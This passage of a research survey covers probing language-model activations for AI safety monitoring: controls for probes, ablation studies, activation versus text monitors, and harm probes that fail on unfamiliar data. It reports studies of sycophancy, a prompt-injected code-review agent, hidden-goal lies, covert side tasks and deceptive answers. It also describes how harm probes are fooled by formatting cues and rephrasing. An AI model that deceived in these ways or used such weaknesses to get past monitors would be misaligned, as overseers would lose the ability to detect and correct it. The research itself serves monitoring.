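Overlap between the training and test data can also inflate a probe's accuracy. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) examined 17 datasets commonly used for probing grammar and meaning. In one tagging dataset, 97% of the test items also occurred in the training data, always with the same tag, so a lookup table would have got them right. Removing such items cut the accuracy of a linear probe from about 66% to 25% on an untrained BERT, but only from about 97% to 83% on the trained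 BERT. For recognising names of people, places and organisations, the scores on the remaining items were 36% on the untrained BERT and 88% on the trained one.

Not every task showed such a gap. On one dataset, a linear probe that predicted whether two words were grammatically linked was 64% accurate on the trained BERT and 63% accurate on the untrained one. A probe with a hidden layer reached 87% and 80%. A harm benchmark built from a few templates could hide or exaggerate the backbone's contribution in the same way if its test set contains near-copies of the training prompts.

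Ray Choudhury and Kalra also dispute that description length is an inherently better measure than accuracy. For a simple probe with p weights and n training examples, the probe's own description length is roughly (p/2) log n, whether the activations come from a trained or an untrained model. By that formula, any difference in total length reflects how well the probe fits the data, which accuracy already measures once the easy test items are removed. But the formula assumes a large n, and they limit their criticism to large datasets. With fifty labelled examples of a new harm, how quickly a probe learns could still be informative.

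Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) argue in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* that even when a probe does clearly better on the trained backbone, this does not show that the backbone computed the concept. They trained a small probe to name neighbouring words, from a vocabulary of 8,282, using the activations at a single word. In BERT's best layers, the probe correctly named the next word 62% of the time, the previous word 51%, words two positions away 24% and words three positions away 15%. On BERT's input embeddings, before any layer had mixed in the context, the figures were between 6% and 12%.

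A probe that receives only one word's activations therefore still gets imprecise information about the words around it. It might learn grammar from those words, as a classifier reading the text could. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis and find that the usual controls cannot reject it. A probe that predicts real tags better than random ones is consistent with the hypothesis, because neighbouring words help predict only the real tags. A probe that does better on a trained model than on an untrained one is also consistent with it, because training may just make the neighbouring words easier to decode. In a scam letter, for instance, training might make "pension", "urgent" and "transfer" all easy to decode at the final token. A probe would then do better on the trained model even if that model had no concept of a scam.

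Kunz and Kuhlmann also trained probes on few examples. They reasoned that if a layer contains ready-made grammar, its advantage over plain word embeddings should be greatest when labels are scarce. But with 512 or fewer examples, probes on both of their grammar tasks did better on BERT's input embeddings than on its sixth layer, the best one for these tasks. The width of the input also made a difference. When they lengthened ELMo's word embeddings by repeating them, which adds no information, the probe learned faster and temporarily overtook a probe on ELMo's first trained layer. Success with few labels is therefore better evidence if the comparison uses inputs of equal width.

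Truth is harder to detect than part of speech, and probes for it can fail completely on an untrained model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of probe to distinguish true from false statements about which class an animal belongs to, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the probes on 70% of the statements and tested them on the rest. All four had an AUROC of 1.0 on the trained model. On a copy with random weights, two linear probes scored 0.50, a probe with hidden layers scored 0.52, and a probe based on the difference between the average true and average false activations scored 0.58.

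The result shows that these probes could not produce the distinction from their labels and the architecture alone. The task also makes the result fairly convincing, because whether "a shark is a fish" is true depends on the match between the animal and the class, not on either word alone. As with the mismatched invoices, a linear probe that could see only which words were present would do no better than chance if each word were equally common in true and false statements. Random layers contain random mixtures of words, which might have supplied the nonlinear step that a linear probe lacks, but here they evidently did not. The trained model must therefore have computed something about how well the animal and the class go together.

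A probe that separates true from false statements may be detecting word association rather than truth. "Shark" and "fish" often occur together in text, so a measure of association would also classify "a shark is a fish" as true. Negation can distinguish the two, because "a shark is not a fish" contains the same associated words but is false. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Alternatively, a smaller model may represent both truth and association, and a probe trained only on affirmative statements, where the two coincide,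 may have learned association.

The randomised test covered one topic and one layer, which Bao and colleagues had chosen because it best separated true from false statements in the trained model. The test also provides little evidence about harms whose warning signs simply add up, where a linear probe might do fairly well even with a randomised backbone. Each harm needs its own baseline, and a count of the words in each request is another useful baseline.

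### Deleted directions

Passing all these controls would show that training put something relevant into the activations, but the model might still not use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some models saw a mixture of tenses, while others saw only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so knowing the tense could not help them. They then used a probe to predict the tense of new sentences. For one design, the probe was right 82.9% of the time on the model trained with mixed tenses and 82.8% of the time on the model trained only with the past tense, compared with 50% for guessing.

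Much of this came from word embeddings from an earlier training run. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the two figures fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, still above chance and almost equal. They also built an artificial task in which a model had to check whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half the strings, where it was irrelevant to the task. Probes could still detect the "c" from the activations well above chance.

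To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can delete it and watch the model's behaviour. Let ŵ be the direction of a linear probe's weights, scaled to length 1. Deleting that direction, also called ablating it, means replacing the activations h with

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

and letting the model continue from h′. The probe now gives every text the same score, since nothing remains along the direction it reads.

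Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeated this step. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted its directions, trained a new probe on what remained, and continued until no linear probe did better than guessing. Then they had BERT predict words from the edited activations. To check that any damage to the predictions came from losing that property, they also tried deleting the same number of random directions. They also gave the model the true labels back and retrained its output stage, to see whether its accuracy recovered.

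Before the deletions, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy, an easy task because the words were visible in its input. Deleting information about broad part-of-speech categories lowered accuracy to 62%, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 90%. When BERT had to fill in hidden words instead, the edited model replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". A probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, against 59% for guessing, but deleting this information left word accuracy at 94%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage that deletion caused.

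Elazar and colleagues made these deletions at BERT's last layer, and they note that earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. "Unused" therefore means unused from that layer onwards. Some of the large effects are also doubtful. To remove grammatical dependencies, they had to delete 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, which reduced accuracy to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions reduced it almost as much, to 12%.

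Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, reran three of these experiments with two methods that delete fewer directions. Mean projection deletes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average activation and the average of all other classes. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use. For dependencies, each method deleted 41 directions, whereas repeated probing deleted 779. The table shows BERT's word accuracy after each deletion and, in brackets, after deleting the same number of random directions. Accuracy without any deletion was 94.1%.

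| Deleted property | Repeated probing | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With repeated probing, random deletions did more damage than targeted ones for two of the three properties, so those two results don't show whether BERT uses the properties. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted deletions did more damage than random ones every time. BERT seems to use all three properties, but deleting the dependencies lowers its score by 7 to 15 points, not 85.

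Deleting too little causes the opposite problem. Many experimenters delete only the direction their probe found and, if the model's behavior doesn't change, conclude that the model did not need the information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a small counterexample. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y). The old probe is now useless, but a new one can read y perfectly from the second copy. The model's accuracy stays the same if it uses the second copy and collapses if it uses the first, but y is still there in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model needs it.

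Jiang then trained small networks of five designs on three tasks: tracking whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, combining a series of reorderings, and counting the depth of nested brackets. After deleting one direction, Jiang trained a fresh probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the fresh probe's accuracy was within two points of the original probe's. On the bit and reordering tasks, deleting one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that they did not use the information. Repeated deletion, as in amnesic probing, removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and design. Random deletions of the same size removed at most 4%.

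Repeated deletion removes only what a linear probe can read, and its results varied widely between runs. In one run, a new probe's accuracy fell to 51%, close to chance, but the network still performed the task as well as before. Jiang's largest deletion tests used pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and the deletion was incomplete in most of those runs. The basic check takes little effort, though. If researchers delete a "fraud" direction and the model still refuses just as many scams, they should first train another fraud probe on the edited activations to see whether it can still detect fraud.

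Several studies of truth and decision-making in larger models also find that a probe can read information from a model's activations even when changing the probe's direction has little effect on the output. Jiang's objection applies to some of them. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe on Minerva-7B distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, but deleting the probe's direction changed the model's output in only three cases. The model may have kept another copy of the information unless a new probe also fails after the deletion.

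Other researchers add a direction instead of deleting it, which is called steering. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a probe that recovered the truth perfectly, but small pushes along its direction had no consistent effect on how often the model answered truthfully. *Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a probe on Google's Gemma that could detect whether an earlier gain or loss had been realised, but steering along its direction did not reliably change the model's choices between risks. A failed push is also weak evidence that the model does not use the information, since the push may have been too small or may have missed the part of the activations that the model uses.

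Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False", and used a sparse autoencoder to split its activations into 16,384 components. They ranked the components by how closely each aligned with the direction of a truth probe, and again by how strongly each affected the model's choice between the two answers. The top 100 components in each ranking had only 12 in common. That is far more than the 0.6 or so expected by chance, but it means that most of the components the probe weighted heavily had little influence on the answer.

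Tiwari and colleagues confirmed this by deleting components. Deleting 54 that ranked high on both lists flipped 27% of the answers. Deleting components that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The probe's direction therefore mixes information that the model uses with information that it mostly does not use. The experiment covered one model and one task, and the autoencoder reproduced the activations only approximately.

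### When it matters whether the model uses the information

Someone who monitors users for misuse can use information that the model ignores, because whether a request is part of a fraud depends on the request and its sender, not on how the model works. Suppose a model drafts a letter asking pensioners for their account details as it would any other letter. If its activations still contain a reliable trace of "pensioners" and "account details", a probe can flag the request, even if that trace had no effect on the draft. Ravichander and colleagues warn against using probes to explain how a model solves its task, but accept them for finding out what information is available to a later system, however it got there. The operator can check such a monitor against requests that people have labelled, without knowing how the model reasons.

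However, information that a model doesn't use may be less durable. In the letter-string experiment, models with fewer hidden units did their task just as well but kept less information about the irrelevant "c". Compressing or retraining a backbone could therefore remove information that the monitor relies on without changing the model's ordinary performance, so developers would need to retest the monitor after every such update.

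A claim about the model's own knowledge or intent is different because it concerns what produces the model's behaviour. Suppose a model repeats a medical myth and a truth probe marks the statement as false. The model may have used that information and said the opposite, which would be something like a lie. Or its activations may contain a trace of the many articles debunking the myth, but no later layer uses that trace, in which case the model made a mistake. The probe gives the same score in both cases, but the developer should respond differently, because training against deception would do little to correct a mistake.

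Even a deletion that changes a model's answers may not show whether the model represents the truth but suppresses it. When Tiwari and colleagues deleted 16 components that mattered to both the probe and the model, 90 of 800 answers flipped, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The model did not become more accurate. The deletion pushed it towards "False" regardless of the facts and did not reveal suppressed correct answers. To show suppression, an experiment would have to change the model's information about a particular fact and find that its answer about that fact changes accordingly.

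If the labels for a misbehaviour probe record what the model did, such as whether its code cheated on a test, the probe predicts an outcome that someone can check, and no claim about intent is needed. If a probe flags "intent to sabotage" in a model that has never sabotaged anything, there is no such record to check it against, so evidence that the model acts on the information the probe detects becomes much more important.

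## Comparisons with readers that lack the model's original activations

Suppose a user hints at the answer they want and a chatbot gives it. A probe on the chatbot's activations predicts quite accurately whether the hint changed the answer. The probe may be using information found only in the activations from that conversation, or it may be using cues in the transcript, such as how strongly the user hinted. To find out, researchers train another reader on the same labels without giving it the original activations. If this reader predicts just as well, the activations were not the only source of the information needed for the prediction. Researchers often call information "privileged" if a model's activations reveal it and its text does not.

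If a probe only ties with a reader that lacks the model's activations, the model may still represent the concept, because the reader may use a model that represents it too. If the probe does better, the interpretation depends on the label. When the text determines whether a request is harmful, the activations can only make that information easier to extract, by the data processing inequality. But the text may not determine a fact about the model itself, such as whether a hint changed its answer, so the activations might supply information that a reader without them could not get.

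### Reading a fact about the text

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 logic exercises to Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. Each exercise listed some premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Half did, and the others contained one change that made them invalid, such as two swapped names. The model answered "YES" every time. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for forms of argument not in the probe's training data.

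A measure of word overlap between premises and conclusion reached only 0.76, and a probe on a general-purpose text encoder reached 0.64, so the task seems to need something that a language model computes. A different language model can also provide it, since a probe on the activations of Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with about six times as many parameters as the original model, reached 0.99 on the same exercises.

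Much of the information was also available at the model's output. Before answering, a language model computes a score for each possible next token. The margin, which is the gap between the scores for "YES" and "NO", ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89 without any training. The model always answered "YES" because "YES" had the higher score in every exercise. Moving the threshold on the margin raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. On the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's lead over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008.

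In another of their tasks, an ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model has to judge a statement about where it ends up. Every wrong position was correct for some other path, so the position alone did not indicate whether the statement was true. On long paths, the probe's AUROC was 0.58 and the margin's was 0.54. On paths of two or three moves, they were 0.70 and 0.59. The text always determines where the ant is, but the model apparently could not track its position over many moves, and the linear probe could not add up the moves itself.

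### Predicting whether a hint changed the answer

Comparing two different models doesn't isolate the effect of access to the original activations, because the other model may be better at the task. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using the same model for every reader and changing only the text around the interaction.

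For their sycophancy task, they gave a model anecdotes from an online forum and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. The model had to answer with a single letter and could not write out any reasoning. It answered each question twice, once with a hint about what the user thought and once without. Let q be the answer with the hint, q_c the answer without it, and q* the answer that the hint suggests. The label is

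y = 1 if q = q* and q_c ≠ q*, and y = 0 if q = q_c = q*

Oldfield and colleagues dropped the cases in which the model did not follow the hint, so every remaining transcript contains a hint and an answer that agrees with it. A monitor therefore has to predict what the model would have answered without the hint, and cannot succeed just by noticing the agreement. In a second task, an agent reviewed a proposed code change, and the tool that fetched the change also returned an injected instruction to accept it. The monitor had to predict whether the agent would have rejected the change without that instruction.

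Their monitor is a low-rank reader, a small trained addition to the frozen backbone. In each layer, it changes three of the attention mechanism's weight matrices from W to

W + m·(α/R)·BA

B and A are the trained matrices, α is a constant, and R is the rank, which limits how many directions the addition can use. Oldfield and colleagues set R to 1, so BA can add only multiples of a single direction to each matrix's output. The switch m is 0 throughout the original interaction and becomes 1 at a special marker token after it, so the unmodified model produces all the activations of the interaction. A question follows the marker, such as whether the answer would have changed without the hint, and the modified model answers "Yes" or "No". It can attend to what the model stored at every layer for every earlier token.

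A trained reader might ignore the activations' finer details and rely only on the words. To test this, Oldfield and colleagues either added a random vector to Qwen3-14B's activations at the answer token or subtracted it. The trained readers could distinguish the two cases, even though the text contained no information about which was which.

They then trained separate readers on three altered versions of each transcript, always to predict what had happened in the original run:

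- **Paraphrased:** another model rewords the user's text, which keeps the meaning but loses the exact wording.
- **Serialised:** the words stay the same, but the whole conversation becomes one user message, with tags to show who wrote what.
- **System-prompted:** the words and the layout stay the same, but a new instruction at the start explains that this is a replay of an earlier conversation.

The table shows the mean AUROC over five training runs, along with two baselines. "Untrained" is the model's own answer to the monitoring question. "Margin" is the difference between the scores for the two possible answers in the original run.

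| Reader | Sycophancy, Qwen3-14B | Sycophancy, Qwen3-32B | Sycophancy, Gemma-4-12B | Sycophancy, Gemma-4-31B | Code review, Qwen3-14B | Code review, Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
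| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Readers with the original activations did better than all three controls in every column, but their lead over the strongest control was never more than 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B on the sycophancy task, the lead was 0.004, and the 95% confidence interval included zero. The lead looks somewhat larger on a metric that requires a threshold. The best F1 score for Qwen3-32B was 0.86 with the original activations and 0.82 without them.

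The paraphrased version did worst on the sycophancy task, but this is weak evidence about the value of activations, because an ordinary text monitor would have the exact wording. The serialised and system-prompted versions are closer to what an operator could do with a saved transcript. They nearly match the original, which suggests that a model rereading a transcript recomputes most of what the reader needs. These results don't show that the reader learned the concept from its labels, since all these readers use the same backbone. Testing that would require a reader built on a different one. Oldfield and colleagues mention a separate study by Karvonen and colleagues (2026) that found no gain in prediction from methods with access to activations.

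Access to the original activations seems to matter more when the model's behaviour is sensitive to wording. In about a sixth of the test cases for Qwen3-14B, the label for the original text differed from the label for its paraphrase, because the model's answer without the hint changed with the phrasing. All the readers did worse on these cases. The margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. Readers with the original activations still did best for every model, often by a wider gap. Oldfield and colleagues do not claim to know why, but perhaps a close decision depends on details of the original run that a replay in a new context does not reproduce.

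In a further test on Qwen3-14B, the reader received only the run without a hint and had to predict whether a given hint would change the answer. Access to the model's original activations helped there too.

These results come from questions with two possible answers, and Oldfield and colleagues caution that the margin may not work for behaviour that unfolds over a long task. They ran the code-review task only on the two smaller models, because the larger ones accepted or rejected nearly every change. They also did not study how the advantage varies with model size.

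### Predicting whether a model will be right

A model's chance of answering a question correctly should depend on what it has memorised, so correctness is a natural place to look for privileged information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on activations at the end of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. They did this for Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using each model's own activations and then those of the other models.

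On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no general advantage over outside sources in predicting its correctness. The only exception was Gemma on factual questions, where its own activations did better by about 0.02 AUROC. Gemma's activations were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' correctness, so they seem to be more informative about questions in general. Much of the signal came from the topic. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each factual question to a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their performance above chance.

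However, the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe on Llama could predict Qwen's success fairly well just by predicting Llama's. Ashuach and colleagues then tested the probes, without retraining them, only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better than the other model's activations did, on all three factual datasets. When a 32-billion-parameter model was added to the comparison, the lead for the three smaller models was between 0.015 and 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. The lead was close to zero in the early layers and grew with depth, as one would expect if it came from facts that the model retrieves as it processes the question.

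This selection of questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because whatever it has learned about Llama's success now makes its predictions worse. The lead therefore overstates what an operator would gain on ordinary traffic. But the selection cannot fully explain the lead, because the same procedure produced none in mathematics. Outside activations did as well or better there, probably because the difficulty of a math problem depends little on which model attempts it.

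### When the words are the same

Text monitors should do worst when the transcript contains no information about the label. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested such a case with two models, one set up to have a particular hidden goal and one without it. Both denied having the goal, so one denial was a lie and the other was honest. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a text monitor would have no basis for telling the lies from the honest denials. A probe on the activations separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen on other data, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

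The labels probably did not teach the probe this distinction. It was trained on about 153,000 transcripts, with labels marking statements that contradicted something earlier in the same transcript or, in some cases, a well-known fact. The probe is a small transformer and could learn a good deal from so much data, but nothing in the data identified which of the two models had the hidden goal. Any differences besides honesty between the two separately trained models would not alone explain why their scores fell on the correct sides of a threshold chosen in advance.

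The gain is much smaller when a text monitor's input includes the relevant actions. In two tests in which agents secretly pursued a side task, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. These differences may not come only from access to activations. The text monitors were prompted general-purpose language models, while the probes were trained on thousands of examples of deception. The monitors also lacked the agent's system prompt and reasoning, whereas an agent's activations can reflect its instructions.

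Hollinsworth and colleagues describe earlier comparisons as mixed. They list Parrack and colleagues (2025) among the studies in which probes did at least as well as text monitors. In another study, however, access to a model's internals did not help an AI agent audit the model. Cooney and colleagues (2026) had found probes ineffective in the same hidden-goal setting, so success there may depend heavily on the probe and its training data.

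### When the reader supplies the answer

A powerful reader can also report things that are not in the activations. Some researchers use a second language model, a verbaliser, to describe a model's activations in words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two such methods on questions like which currency a country uses. With Llama-3.1-8B as both the target and the verbaliser, the better method averaged 64% accuracy, but the model also averaged 64% when it read the text without the activations. With Ministral-8B, reading the text did better, at 68% against 61%.

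A model was also trained to reconstruct the input text from the activations. On most of the questions, answering from the reconstructed text was about as accurate as verbalising the activations. A verbaliser could therefore work by recovering the input text and then drawing on its own knowledge to answer.

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games and trained the target model on their biographies. Verbalisers that had not seen the biographies scored zero on all six kinds of question about these people. They then reversed the arrangement, so that only the verbaliser had learned the facts. A faithful description of the target's activations should have scored zero, but the verbalisers gave the invented facts 12% to 50% of the time. A safety team might therefore mistake a verbaliser's knowledge of how to make a toxin for the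 target's.

A linear probe can bring in knowledge like this only through its training labels, whereas a low-rank reader can also draw on the entire language model that its small trained part steers. When Oldfield and colleagues switch their adapter on, the backbone can use all its layers to work out an answer from the transcript. If such a reader flags a request as fraud, the backbone may have recognised the fraud while replying to the user, or only when given the monitor's question. The concept was present in the original activations only in the first case.

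### Counting the information that training supplies

A reader's training labels may also teach the backbone something new. Researchers call it elicitation when training brings out an ability that a model already has, and teaching when training has to supply the ability. Accuracy after training does not distinguish them, so Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting the bits that the model absorbs from its labels. For n labelled examples, the excess description length is

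EDL = Σ ℓ_(i−1)(x_i, y_i) − n·L_test

The term ℓ_(i−1)(x_i, y_i) is the number of bits needed to encode label i using the model just before it trained on that example. L_test is the average number of bits per label needed to encode the labels of new examples using the fully trained model. The sum resembles the description length that Voita and Titov used for probes, and subtracting L_test removes the uncertainty that remains after training.

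In the earlier example, 1,600 labels took 328 bits to send with one probe and 635 with another that ended up equally good. The finished probes would each need 243 bits for 1,600 new labels, so the excess is 85 bits for the probe that learned quickly and 392 for the one that learned slowly. For random labels, the expected excess is zero, because memorising them does not help with new examples. A small excess therefore suggests elicitation only if training also greatly improved the predictions.

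Donoway and colleagues report large differences between elicitation and teaching in experiments on tasks such as arithmetic and reasoning. For elicitation, small adapters began to do markedly worse than full retraining when they had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter. For teaching, the limit was above 1 bit per parameter. In a more direct test, they first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, and then measured how much information it needed for the target task. Teaching the skill first reduced that amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

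*Bits That Count* (2026), the companion paper on these experiments, reports that a few bits from a single example are sometimes enough for a model to reach a large part of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measures the number of trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full retraining, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it.

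By this standard, even a rank-1 adapter is large. The one that Oldfield and colleagues used on Qwen3-14B has about 900,000 trainable parameters, far more than elicitation seems to need. Their training set for that model had about 7,900 examples, of which 29% were positive, so the labels carried at most about 6,900 bits beyond that base rate, or less than 0.01 bits per parameter. With so few labels, this figure could not have come near 1 bit per parameter, whatever the reader had learned. A low rank and a low number of bits per parameter are therefore weak evidence that the adapter elicited a concept the backbone already had.

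The total number of bits is more informative, but like description length, it is small when the reader only has to add up existing features, as with the lottery adverts. Donoway and colleagues stress that their measure describes how much predictions improve, not what a model represents. A stronger test for a harm monitor would adapt their multiplication experiment by training the same low-rank reader on two versions of a backbone, only one of which had already learned about the harm. If the reader needed about as many bits on both, it would be getting the concept mostly from its labels.

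## Harm probes tested on data unlike their training data

The harmful examples in a training set usually share features other than harm. If most of them are questions and most of the harmless examples are instructions, a probe can score well by detecting questions. Test examples from the same source have the same pattern, so only tests on different data can reveal the mistake.

### Phrasing and alarming words

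In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested harm probes on data unlike their training data, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained a support-vector machine, a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from both classes, on last-layer activations at the last token of each request. Its accuracy was above 98% on new requests from the same sources as the training data.

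They then trained the probe on harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public collection, and harmful questions from one of two other collections. The probe caught between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from a different source, depending on the model and the training set. It caught between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench, another harmful set. It labeled 79% to 95% of the harmless requests in an unfamiliar set as harmless, but only because it now labeled most requests that way. Probes on the largest models did no better overall than probes on smaller ones.

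The familiar data was easy. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on it, and usually above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the backbone has done very little processing, scored 94% to 98%.

Wang and colleagues tested which cues the probes used by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased a sample of the rewrites without changing their harmless meaning, the probes flagged at most 17% of the rephrased versions. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test set full of alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

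These probes clearly relied on phrasing and vocabulary. Wang and colleagues got similar results with other classifiers, other layers and models not yet trained for chat, and concluded that the problem is inherent in probing. Their evidence does not establish this, because all these probes were trained on data with the same kind of flaw.

### How a good backbone can produce a bad probe

Suppose a backbone represents harm perfectly. One activation, h, is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Another, q, is 3 for questions and 0 for instructions. In the training set, every harmful example is a question (q = 3, h = 1) and every harmless one is an instruction (q = 0, h = 0). The boundary farthest from both classes then corresponds to the score

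s = 3q + h − 5

with an alarm when s is above zero. The training examples score 5 and −5, so the probe classifies them all correctly. But a harmful instruction scores −4 and gets through, while a harmless question scores 4 and raises an alarm. The probe relies mainly on q because q differs more between the two classes. If the training set also contained harmful instructions and harmless questions, the best boundary would be at h = 0.5 and the probe would make no mistakes.

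The probe would make the same errors if the backbone represented only questions. Failure on unfamiliar data therefore shows that the probe learned the wrong rule, but not whether the backbone lacks the right one.

The training sets in Wang and colleagues' test resemble this example. Their harmful training examples were mostly questions, whereas AdvBench consists mostly of instructions, like the harmless Alpaca examples. But question form cannot fully explain the results, because the unfamiliar harmless set also contains many questions and the probes classified most of it as harmless. The low catch rates also depend on a threshold, so a probe that catches 0% of HarmBench might still score those requests above most harmless ones.

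Wang and colleagues found evidence that the backbones could recognise the harm. When asked directly, three of the models correctly classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, and almost every harmless request. But that test used only the original requests, whose vocabulary is a strong clue to whether they are harmful, and not the harmless rewrites that had misled the probes. As with the low-rank readers, the models may have recognised the harm only because they were asked about it.

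*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) added a classification instruction to each input before probing the activations. On unfamiliar malicious datasets, this raised the AUROC for Gemma by about 0.03. For Qwen, the instruction beat neutral added text on only four of nine datasets. The instruction may make harm somewhat easier to detect from the activations, but a gain this small leaves most of the problem unsolved.

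A more direct test keeps the backbone and changes the labels. Schwarz did this with the same-topic pairs on which broadly trained probes had scored only 0.70 to 0.86. Training on such pairs raised the AUROC on new pairs to between 0.980 and 0.995 for the three models tested. Probes trained on 70 pairs also reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections of pairs. The activations therefore contained the distinction, but the broadly trained probes had not learned to use it.

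That result shows only that the distinction was decodable. Word-count classifiers trained on the same pairs scored about 0.95, so much of the difference was visible in the wording. Activations had an advantage when the training data was broad, since word-count classifiers trained on broad data scored only 0.54 to 0.57 on the pairs.

Schwarz also built probes from a more varied collection of about 4,000 requests in 24 harmful and 19 harmless categories. One type of probe used no labels from the matched pairs and reached 0.945 to 0.974 on the main set. The varied data probably helped, but these probes also corrected for correlations between activations, so the improvement may come partly from the method.

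### Removing the cues

McKenzie and colleagues took more care to limit surface cues. GPT-4o wrote the training text for both classes, in many tones, lengths and languages and without the most obvious giveaway words. Their probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets, which included medical notes and conversations in which a model uses software tools. The researchers had not used two of the six during development, one on mental health and one on deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers.

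This is good evidence that probes can generalise when the two classes do not differ in format. It is weaker evidence that they can detect harm, because "high-stakes" is an easier target. A doctor's question about an overdose and a poisoner's question are both high-stakes, so the probe never has to distinguish them. GPT-4o also labelled the test data, and the researchers discarded ambiguous cases there too. Some irrelevant cues still affected the probe's scores. Requests that praised "responsible money laundering" misled the probe, and a harmful request scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary.

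Unnoticed cues in training data are hard to remove. In an early example from 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise dangerous requests about biological weapons, as described in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. One classifier used the features of a sparse autoencoder as inputs. A feature that pushed its rating strongly towards harmless responded to instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. These instructions happened to appear mostly in harmless requests in the artificial training data. When the researchers added formatting instructions to harmful requests, both this classifier and an ordinary probe on the activations rated almost all of them harmless.

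Inspecting components helped to find this cue, and the component-based classifier performed better on translated and encoded text, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.90. But using components did not prevent the classifier from learning the coincidental cue.

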